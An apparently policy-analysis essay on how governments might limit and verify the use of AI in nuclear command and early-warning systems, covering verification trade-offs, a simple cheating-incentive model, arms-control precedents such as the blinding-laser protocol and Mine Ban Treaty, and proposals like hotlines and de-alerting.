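The inspectors would also learn a good deal that Russia wanted to hide. To judge a warning program, they would have to know which sensors feed it, what it ignores, and how strong a signal must be to set off an alarm. An attacker could use the same knowledge to evade or deceive the system. In *Arms Control Today* in December 2025, José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender called this problem the "transparency paradox", because the openness that would reassure a rival could also make the country easier to attack.

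*War on the Rocks* takes an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare and applies it to AI. A deal needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the honest side becomes unsafe. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) finds this trade-off in every agreement with monitoring, though it is more severe in some than others. It was mild under New START because covers on the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design. For nuclear warning software, there may be no level of access that meets both conditions, and engineers have not yet invented an equivalent of the covers.

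Governments often make agreements that they cannot check. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, and called this a political choice and a fragile one. So the lack of an inspection method does not rule out an agreement on AI, though it may make one less durable. In a second analysis, Uppsala University (2026) suggests that AI rules could rely on lighter measures than intrusive inspections, such as monitoring requirements. But governments have used light measures mainly for weapons they considered less dangerous, and software in a nuclear warning centre hardly fits that description.

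### What outsiders could check

War on the Rocks lists four useful questions to ask about any verification scheme: what others must observe, who must reveal it, what else the observers would learn, and whether they would detect cheating in time. None of the remedies that experts usually propose does well on all four.

The least demanding measure is a declaration, in which each government would list the nuclear tasks in which it uses AI and those in which it does not. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation favours a public version, in which governments define their AI terms and state their doctrine on AI and nuclear weapons. A declaration exposes little, because a government can say that AI helps to interpret radar data without saying how. It would not by itself reveal a lie, but a rival's intelligence service could compare it with what it learned from intercepted messages, procurement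 records or defectors. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, even after fighting each other in 1999. However, each can check some of those entries with its own satellites, which could not be used to inspect software.

Inspecting physical separation looks more promising, because inspectors could check for an air gap between warning software and the launch system by tracing cables and looking for radio equipment. They would not need to read code or understand how a neural network works, and a government could replace its software as often as it liked without breaking the rule.

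An air gap is hard to inspect because the cables run through some of the most secret rooms in the country, and a plan of the connections would show an enemy which ones to cut. Inspectors would also see only the sites their hosts showed them, and technicians could add a cable the next day. Seals that show whether anyone has opened a cabinet would help detect later changes, but they would not reveal hidden sites. Two governments might start with a mock-up of a command post, where engineers from both sides could work out how to inspect an air gap without learning where the real cables go. The exercise would not prove anything about the real command post, but it would show whether an inspection was possible.

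Exchanging test procedures would expose less. The United States and China could tell each other how they test AI for early warning, such as whether they try it with a failed sensor or check how often tired officers accept a false alarm, while keeping the results to themselves. Su and colleagues note that nuclear-armed states have cooperated before on safety devices such as permissive action links, and each side would have a selfish reason to want the other's tests to be good. But a list of tests can reveal which failures a country fears most, and outsiders could not tell whether the testers followed the procedure.

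Of these measures, exchanging test procedures is the best first step because it could reduce accidents even if neither government trusted the other. Only inspection of an air gap could eventually detect cheating. Such an inspection would not detect a language model that drafts the President's briefing on the permitted side of the gap, so it suits a limit on AI's launch authority much better than a limit on AI advice.

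### When cheating pays

How much verification a limit needs depends on how tempting it is to break. A simple model, purely illustrative, makes this clearer. Suppose a country has promised not to use AI for some nuclear task. If it cheats and nobody finds out, it gains *g*. Others detect the cheating with probability *p*, and detection costs the country *L*, in lost trust, sanctions or a rival's countermeasures. Cheating then pays on average when

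(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*

To deter it, the penalty *L* has to be greater than *g* multiplied by (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 20% | 4 times the gain |
| 50% | The gain itself |
| 90% | About a ninth of the gain |

The chance of detecting forbidden software in a bunker might be 5%, though this figure is a guess. If a government valued the forbidden program as much as a new radar, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed the value of 19 radars to deter it. No court could impose such a penalty on a nuclear-armed state. Inspections that raised the chance of detection to 50% would reduce the necessary penalty to the value of one radar. But if the inspectors also learned how to blind the country's existing radars, its government would be better off with no agreement.

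The model's result changes when the forbidden use endangers its owner. Suppose letting a machine launch missiles saves a few minutes, which benefits the country by 10 units, and an accidental nuclear war would harm it by a million units. If the machine has a one in 1,000 chance of starting such a war during its service life, the expected harm is 1,000 units. The net gain *g* is then 10 − 1,000, or −990. The country loses by cheating even if the chance of detection is zero, so the limit needs little verification.

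The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a rough parallel. Its parties promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, although the treaty gave them no right to inspect each other's satellites before launch. The promise was easier to make because missiles on the ground were cheaper and easier to control than bombs circling the Earth. In 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. If the officials were right, this new military use had given Russia a stronger reason to break the promise.

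International agreement is easiest on limiting AI launch authority, which almost nobody wants. It is much harder on AI advice, including the lists of options and predictions that worry Kimball, because some serious people think the advice would help. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only minutes to decide can hardly adapt a strike plan today, for example to spare certain targets, and that an AI tool might let him compare the civilian casualties of several options more carefully. A government that believed this would see a positive *g*, and at a 5% chance of detection few penalties would be large enough to deter it.

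The most practical answer is to lower governments' own estimates of what they would gain from using AI in nuclear operations. Evidence that language models give inconsistent advice about nuclear weapons, such as the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, makes both Russia and the United States less tempted to buy the models, and this requires no inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also expects international restrictions to be hard to verify, and recommends that governments manage the risks through limits they impose on themselves.

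The model leaves out a good deal, including the fact that leaders act on the danger they perceive, which may not be the real one. If a contractor persuaded a president that the machine had only a one in a million chance of starting a war by accident, the president's estimate of the expected loss in the example would fall from 1,000 units to 1, even though the machine was no safer. The apparent gain would then be 9, and at a 5% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed 171 to deter him.

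A country might keep its promise without verification, simply because breaking it would be foolish, but it may still need verification to convince its rivals. A rival that cannot see the software might assume the worst and shorten its own response time. The Observer Research Foundation reports that countries without nuclear weapons worry that such uncertainty about how far a rival has adopted AI makes everyone less secure.

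The model also assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest country, that detection comes early enough to matter, and that a government acts as a single decision-maker. In practice, a military command might install a tool without telling the diplomats who had promised that their country would not have it. The gain can also change, because a country may find speed more valuable once its rival speeds up its decisions.

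### Fear of a disarming strike

Countries with nuclear weapons deter attacks by being able to strike back. AI threatens this ability by helping an enemy find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared American technology for tracking mobile launchers. The United States has similar fears. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors could expose American missile submarines, and argued for adding missiles that move by road.

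Beijing could see a limit on AI in NC3 as a poor bargain, because China would restrict the software that helps it react to an attack while the United States kept the software that finds Chinese missiles. Su and colleagues mention Australian, British and American work on using AI to process sonar data and track Chinese submarines. That work can only strengthen Beijing's suspicion.

The best reply is that denying launch authority to a machine doesn't make missiles easier to find. A government that fears for its launchers can hide them better, move them more often or protect their communications, and still leave time for a human decision. Su and colleagues also suggest limits on behaviour. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for avoiding dangerous incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. Each navy could see whether the other was following the rules, but no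 one can observe an algorithm in this way. Similar rules could discourage underwater drones from harassing missile submarines, although submarine crews trying to stay hidden would be poorly placed to report violations.

### Pressure for speed

A country that fears losing its weapons may plan to launch them before the enemy's warheads land. Russia and the United States have that option. The Pentagon claims that China is making progress towards it, according to the Arms Control Association, but China has not confirmed this. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, has said that China can react "within a few minutes".

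Time pressure is worst in South Asia. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's Prime Minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had political reasons to dramatize the danger, but the two countries are so close that flight times are certainly very short. A prime minister could not consult advisers in 45 seconds, so a promise of human control would seem impossible to keep.

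Software would not solve that problem either, because a radar track does not show what kind of warhead a missile carries, however fast the computer analysing it. A country that can survive one missile does better to wait and see what it was. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes a proposal called "default-to-delay", under which a warning system that received strange data would automatically slow the process down. The idea is sensible, but an attacker might feed the system strange data to gain time. The proposal would work best for a country whose weapons could survive an attack during the delay.

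Governments also fear missing a real attack (a false negative). The usual argument against AI in early warning is about false alarms, and it will not persuade an officer whose main worry is that his radar will miss a stealthy missile. He might accept more false alarms to reduce that risk. A serious negotiation would have to discuss both kinds of error, since reducing one often increases the other.

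### Shared networks

The entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems makes it hard to decide what an agreement should cover. According to Fujimoto and Benz, integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces in conventional war. Kimball warns that this would add cyberattacks to the conventional operations that a country might misread, such as jamming a shared satellite. The European Leadership Network adds that AI and cyber weapons make it harder to tell a malfunction from manipulated data or a deliberate attack.

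Countries without nuclear weapons can also use AI against nuclear forces, and an agreement among the nuclear powers would not bind them. Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. In November 2024, Russia revised its doctrine to allow nuclear use against a country without nuclear weapons if a nuclear-armed state supports that country's aggression.

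Governments could promise not to attack or hack each other's nuclear warning and command systems, as the Future of Life Institute's framework proposes. For the promise to work, each government would have to say which satellites and networks it meant, which would give its enemies a list of its most valuable targets. If it listed a satellite that also guided conventional forces, an opponent would suspect it of claiming protection for ordinary military equipment. Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones would be a better solution, but it would be expensive and take years.

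### Unequal arsenals and the end of New START

Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* gives estimates of more than 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China has long said that the other two must reduce their stockpiles substantially before it accepts limits on its own. An equal limit near the American level would barely restrain China, and capping China at its present level would leave it permanently far behind. Washington replies that the gap is closing, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

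The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, describes it as the last binding framework for transparency about American and Russian strategic forces. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The Council for a Livable World (2025) credits such agreements with helping to cut the world's arsenals from about 70,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War to about 12,000.

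The treaty had no rules on AI, but its end removed the limit on deployed warheads, which had given each side a reason to be less afraid of a disarming strike. The two governments also lost a standing commission where their experts could raise questions about new weapons. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, observes that countries need arms control most when intense competition makes it hardest to trust each other.

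China's terms for arms control need not block a limit on AI. A rule that no machine may order a launch would apply equally to a country with 600 warheads and one with 5,000. China has already agreed to a sentence about human control with the United States while refusing to discuss warhead numbers. But the difference in arsenal size matters again once talks turn to transparency, because the country with fewer weapons and command posts has more to lose if an inspector learns where they are.

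### AI as a race

The United States objects more broadly to international bodies governing AI at all. Klare links its votes at the United Nations to President Trump's call to win a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". In September 2026 an American representative told the Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI, according to CNews, a Russian technology news site. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for restrictions and closer cooperation, and accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their superiority through monopoly.

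Both positions suit the countries that hold them. Trump told the United Nations that the United States was far ahead in AI and intended to stay ahead, and a country in the lead has little reason to accept new rules. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, is openly suspicious of China's motives, saying that China knows it is behind in advanced models and chips and so gains if everyone else slows down. The institute also says that AI is a general-purpose technology, which governments cannot count and cap as they would a class of weapons.

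That argument is a good one against treating AI as a kind of missile, but a poor one against a rule about nuclear launch, which would restrict a single use and leave chips, laboratories and commercial models alone. War on the Rocks suggests that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could escape destruction, and that a race for AI may lack this basis because the winner might gain a lasting monopoly. The basis still exists for nuclear launch, because a lead in language models would not protect an American city from a missile that Russia fired by mistake or in response to something an American computer did.

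### Where each country stands

The United States risks little by promising human control, since it has submarines that can survive an attack and publishes more about its command system than any other country. It prefers to make that promise alone or with selected partners because it leads in AI and distrusts the United Nations. It would be more likely to accept a short agreement with China than a UN rule with the same wording.

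China has a smaller arsenal than the United States, a shorter record of building early-warning systems, and less advanced AI. It would benefit from general rules that might slow the Americans down, but disclosing details about its own forces would put it at a disadvantage. So at the Security Council it calls for cooperation on AI, but it abstained on the resolution about nuclear command. At Shenzhen, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three leaders to communicate in a crisis. Neither proposal would require China to open a command post to outsiders.

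Russia has an arsenal as large as America's, but it trails in AI, and cheap drones have damaged parts of its nuclear forces. Vague language lets it avoid specific limits, including on whatever remains of Perimeter. In the autumn of 2026 a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution called for wider access to the technology and explicitly excluded military uses. Russia could therefore benefit from other countries' technology without accepting new limits on its own weapons.

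Britain and France keep missile submarines hidden at sea, so neither has to fire before an enemy's warheads land. Their promise could safely include the actions that inform a decision. But their arsenals are small, which gives them good reason to keep the details of their command systems secret, and they voted against the UN's request for published policies.

India faces two nuclear-armed rivals and says it would not use nuclear weapons first, which reduces its need for speed. The Observer Research Foundation wants India to modernise its command system so that it can still retaliate after an attack. A loose promise of human control would allow this modernisation. Pakistan is weaker in conventional forces and has very little warning time, so it supports the principle of human control while insisting that rivals also discuss AI outside NC3. Nazir and Imtiaz observe that competition among three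 powers is replacing the contest between two. India faces the same complication, because whatever it builds to deter China also alarms Pakistan.

Israel's nuclear secrecy rules out any detailed reporting. North Korea has the least reason to agree to anything. Its leader may expect a war to begin with an attempt to kill him. If so, a credible threat of automatic retaliation has some value to him, and even automated launch might not have the negative *g* it would have elsewhere. The other eight nuclear-armed states could still reach an agreement without North Korea. The United States and Russia hold more than 10,000 of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads.

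## What would make limits last

To last, a limit on AI in nuclear operations must survive a change of government, a crisis and a rival's technical advance. An agreement between the United States and the other eight nuclear-armed states would achieve little if the next American president could quietly drop it, or if generals set it aside in the first hour of a crisis.

Few rules would survive a change of president, a military crisis and news that a rival is doing what the rule forbids, though many would survive one of these. Suppose the United States decides in 2027 to forbid software that ranks nuclear strike options for the President. In January 2029 a new president takes office whose advisers consider the rule outdated. A year later American and Chinese warships collide, both countries put forces on alert, and a general argues that the software would save two minutes. Intelligence officials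 then report that China has had such a program for months.

American landmine policy shows how easily a national rule can fail the first test. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) recounts that the United States never joined the 1997 treaty and that its presidents have gone back and forth on whether it should. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted the use of the mines that the treaty bans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded that policy in a December 2025 memo, which removed the geographic limits and let commanders decide when to lay some types of mine.

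### Four precedents

| Precedent | Who pushed for it | What it covers | How others can check | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet withdrawals, 1991 | Presidents Bush and Gorbachev | Most short-range nuclear weapons deployed abroad or at sea | No agreed inspections | Outlasted the Soviet Union, then partly eroded |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Sweden, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | No inspections | No army is known to use them regularly |
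| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Canada, other governments and a coalition of campaigners | Using, making, storing or transferring antipersonnel mines | Government reports and a yearly independent review | Countries destroyed 55 million mines, but five parties left |
| TPNW, 2017 | Countries without nuclear weapons, and campaigners | All nuclear weapons activity, including threats | Existing inspections of civilian nuclear material | 75 parties, none of them nuclear-armed |

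Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such lasers were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, an article on the Red Cross's website.

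Blinding laser weapons already existed by 1995. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reported that a Chinese state company had shown a "laser disturber" at an arms fair and advertised that it could injure people's eyesight. On 31 August the United States approved a contract for 50 prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser. Governments adopted the ban on blinding lasers six weeks later. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the weapons were then close to large-scale production.

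The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is narrow. It does not forbid countries to develop or make the weapons, and it allows other military lasers, such as range finders, if armed forces take precautions against blinding people. At least 109 countries have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have treated the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for banning a weapon before armies use it, notably in Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof objected in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that the comparison overlooks crucial distinctions. One obvious distinction is that armies gave up little military value with the laser, because a soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him instead.

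Landmines were much harder to give up because armies had millions in stock and plans that depended on them. The conference that adopted the laser ban was also meant to tighten the rules on mines, but it did not complete that task, according to SIPRI. Canada and a coalition of campaigners then organised separate negotiations and had a treaty within two years, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

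The treaty achieved a great deal anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks. Abramson notes that even the United States used the banned mines only once after the 1990s, in Afghanistan in 2002.

Then Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would leave the treaty. Poland had destroyed more than a million mines by 2016. It now plans to make new ones, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country would soon be able to mine its eastern borders within 48 hours, according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*.

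Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict. It announced instead that it was "suspending" the treaty, and has since made and used new mines. The other parties rejected the suspension, so the rule remained formally in force but did not restrain an army fighting for its country's survival. Fear does not always drive governments away from the treaty. Lebanon joined in May 2026, in the middle of a conflict (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026).

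The 1991 withdrawal pledges were not legally binding. Bush announced his a month after a failed coup in Moscow had raised fears about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union dissolved within three months, but the pledges survived the change of government because President Boris Yeltsin of Russia confirmed and extended Gorbachev's promises in January 1992.

The US and Russian pledges have weakened since. Russia said in 2023 that it had moved short-range nuclear weapons into Belarus, and the US Congress has funded a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, a type of weapon that Bush had removed from them. Still, the pledges kept thousands of weapons out of service for decades without inspections, largely because neither country thought it still needed them.

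No country has left the TPNW, but none of its parties had nuclear weapons to give up, so the treaty has never faced the kind of pressure that led Eastern European countries to leave the mine ban. It has, however, led its parties to agree, at their December 2026 conference, on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### What went with survival

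The mine ban had the most outside scrutiny of these precedents, and it is the one that lost members. Governments on Russia's border left because they came to believe they needed mines, and no amount of reporting would have changed their minds. The laser ban and the 1991 withdrawals had no inspections but held up better because they covered weapons that their owners could do without.

Limits also seem more likely to last when the feared rival accepts them. Russia and China joined the laser protocol, and Gorbachev matched Bush within days, but Russia never joined the mine ban. A rule must also look fair to the country that is behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to research summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy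 in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

Four cases prove little, especially when they involve very different weapons. Armies might have lost interest in blinding lasers even without the laser protocol of the 1990s, and nobody can test that. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found scholars worried about the same problems: too few cases, biased records and no way to observe what would have happened otherwise. She argues that such comparisons are still useful as warnings, even where the technologies differ.

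A ban on AI launch authority looks more like the ban on blinding lasers, because few governments would miss what it forbids. A limit on software that drafts strike options looks more like the landmine ban, because armed forces have reasons to want such software and a frightened government might decide it couldn't do without it. That limit would need more than a promise to last.

Limits on AI in nuclear operations would also be easier to abandon secretly than the ban on mines. Poland had to give six months' notice to leave the mine ban treaty, and did so in public. A military command that installed a forbidden program would give no notice, and a nuclear crisis might be over in an hour. The best protection during a crisis is equipment that makes the forbidden act difficult. If no cable connects the warning software to the launch system, a general cannot easily add one in ten minutes, even if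 the President has been persuaded to allow it.

### Making a limit harder to drop

The easiest step is for the five nuclear-weapon states to publish their nuclear doctrine, as the Future of Life Institute has asked them to do. The institute also wants them to add AI terms to the nuclear glossary their officials have already written together. A new president can still change a published rule, but the change is easier to notice, as it was with the Political Declaration.

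Kimball thinks national policies change too easily to be relied on. He proposes a standing group of governmental experts that would receive regular reports from nuclear-armed states, discuss the dangers and consider further limits. For example, a government might send a list of its AI tools each year, and the group could ask why a tool listed as a maintenance aid one year was listed as a planning assistant the next.

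A weakness of this idea is that governmental experts work under instructions. A Russian colonel, for example, is unlikely to say that his own ministry's report is incomplete. The yearly review of the mine ban is blunter because campaigners write it, and it lists Greece and Ukraine as still holding forbidden stocks. Publishing at least part of each nuclear report would give independent readers a similar role.

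The other weakness is political. Su and colleagues consider a dedicated forum unrealistic while the nuclear-armed states distrust each other so much. They would begin with existing meetings, perhaps leading to a UN group later. The General Assembly could create such a group but could not oblige the United States or China to report to it. As a possible way round this, the Future of Life Institute suggests an agency that would start with joint training, which exposes few secrets, and take on common test standards once governments were used to working together.

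Matching national laws would better protect a limit against a change of government. An American president can quickly revoke a policy but needs Congress to repeal a statute. If Congress enacted the pending ban on AI launch decisions, Britain and France could pass laws with the same wording, and China and Russia could issue decrees. As in 1991, the countries would not have to negotiate first. No court could enforce a Chinese decree against the party leadership, but the decree would give outsiders a fixed text to compare with later ones.

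Laws offer less protection when governments are afraid. All five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty first got parliamentary approval, through a process that Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls formal but rushed. A sensible law on strike-option software might therefore let a government suspend the limit, but only after public notice and a vote. Officials with a lawful way out would have less reason to cheat. A ban on automated launch should have no such exit, because an automated launch system endangers the country that owns it, whatever its rival has built.

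Communication is the most useful measure during a crisis. The direct link between Washington and Moscow dates from 1963 and has outlasted the Soviet Union, probably because it helps both sides and requires neither to give up weapons. In 2013, the two countries agreed on another link for cyber incidents. The Future of Life Institute wants a channel for reporting AI malfunctions in nuclear command systems, and Su and colleagues think hotlines for AI incidents could be especially relevant to India and Pakistan.

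A useful message would identify the system that had failed, describe how the failure might appear on the other side's screens, and explain what the sender was doing about it. Officers would need a standard form and regular practice so that they didn't have to write the message from scratch in an emergency. The recipient might still suspect a trick or not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

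### Reducing the need for speed

The general in the opening example wants his two minutes because American plans allow the President to launch before enemy warheads land, and none of these measures changes those plans. If the plans changed, much of the demand for faster software would disappear.

A government could start by ending its plans for launch on warning. In the earlier example of a ten-minute deadline, the radar report came too late for the President's discussion. If he did not intend to launch before an attack had struck, the report would arrive in plenty of time. He could also recognize a false alarm, because nothing would explode.

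De-alerting goes further by making the weapons physically slower to fire. Crews might store warheads apart from their missiles, for example, or disable launch equipment so that it takes hours to repair. Bush did something like this in 1991, when he took American bombers off round-the-clock alert and stood down missiles due for retirement. If preparing a missile took six hours, software that saved two minutes would shorten the process by about half a per cent, so under the incentive model the gain from cheating would almost disappear.

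Kimball asks nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Gryazin, writing for the European Leadership Network, argues that the main aim of risk reduction should be to preserve decision time. He proposes de-alerting, along with advance notice of military exercises so that officers do not mistake a drill for preparations to attack.

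Supporters of deterrence reply that slower forces may be more vulnerable. An enemy who knew that American land-based missiles needed six hours to prepare might hope to destroy them first. De-alerting could also make a crisis worse, because both sides would race to reassemble their weapons and the first to finish would have an advantage. Satellites would show activity that looked just like preparation for a first strike. This is a serious objection to taking every weapon off alert.

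The pressure to launch quickly is much weaker for countries with submarines hidden at sea, such as Britain and France. The United States could stop planning to launch its land-based missiles on warning and still have hundreds of warheads on submarines. The Future of Life Institute puts Russia in the same group, but Russia also keeps a large share of its warheads on land, so it would risk more by waiting to launch. China relies more on mobile launchers, but for decades it stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles and trusted that enough would survive for it to retaliate. India has done much the same.

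This reply would be weaker if AI made submarines easier to find. Faster warning software would not solve that problem, because satellites that detect rocket exhaust cannot warn a submarine's captain of a torpedo.

Ending launch-on-warning plans for land-based missiles is therefore a better first step than taking all forces off alert. The missiles would stay ready, so nobody would have to race to reassemble them, and submarines would operate as before. But rivals cannot see a war plan, so taking some land-based missiles visibly out of readiness, and letting inspectors confirm it, would make the change more believable.

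### From parallel pledges to a treaty

Most proposals assume that governments would begin with promises and gradually move to binding commitments. They could first adopt the same wording in their national pledges, preferably the broader promise on informing and executing decisions. The five nuclear-weapon states would then make the joint declaration that the Future of Life Institute proposes. Their leaders could agree on a short statement and tell officials to work out the details, or officials could do the preparatory work first in their existing talks. After the Security Council had endorsed the declaration, the other nuclear-armed states would join, and it could grow into a wider international instrument.

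Gryazin wants practical measures to proceed alongside treaty talks. His model is the Vienna Document, a European agreement from the end of the Cold War under which governments exchange military information and announce large exercises. In an AI version, countries could begin by voluntarily sharing how they keep humans in control and by announcing exercises that involve autonomous systems.

Kimball would also freeze the number of strategic launchers, the missiles and bombers that carry long-range weapons. He counts fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China including empty silos, and about 96 for Britain and France together. Governments could check a freeze largely with their own satellites. A freeze might ease the fear of falling behind that makes governments reluctant to accept limits on AI, though it would not itself limit AI. China would still have to accept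 a lower number than its rivals.

Su and colleagues suggest a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as the first binding rule. The ban might have to cover any unmanned vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because governments could otherwise evade it by calling their systems conventional. No autonomous nuclear weapon system is thought to be in operation, so this is a good time to act. But Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, so even this ban would require one important country to give something up.

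The last step, a treaty, may take the longest. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to vote for the United States to join, which is hard to imagine in the present climate. Countries might have to rely on matching laws instead for many years.

Critics fear that the sequence would stop after the first step. A government could sign a ban on automated launch, tell its parliament that it had dealt with the problem, and then fill the rest of its command system with AI. Su and colleagues quote experts who say that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to support them. A narrow ban could make every other use of AI in NC3 seem approved, besides seeming to legitimise nuclear use.

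History partly supports the critics. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Most of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests took place after that treaty. A ban on all tests came only in 1996 and has still not entered into force. States have not expanded the laser protocol, which leaves dazzling lasers largely unrestricted.

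The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most radioactive fallout from nuclear testing, and waiting for a complete ban would have meant another three decades of it. But the treaty promised further negotiations without setting a deadline. To answer critics of partial bans, governments could state in a ban on AI launch authority that it approves no other use of AI, and set a date to consider AI in early warning and decision support.

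Gryazin has described a reasonable second step. Leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Governments could adopt the first two requirements without changing their forces. Giving leaders enough time would mean changing war plans as well as forces.
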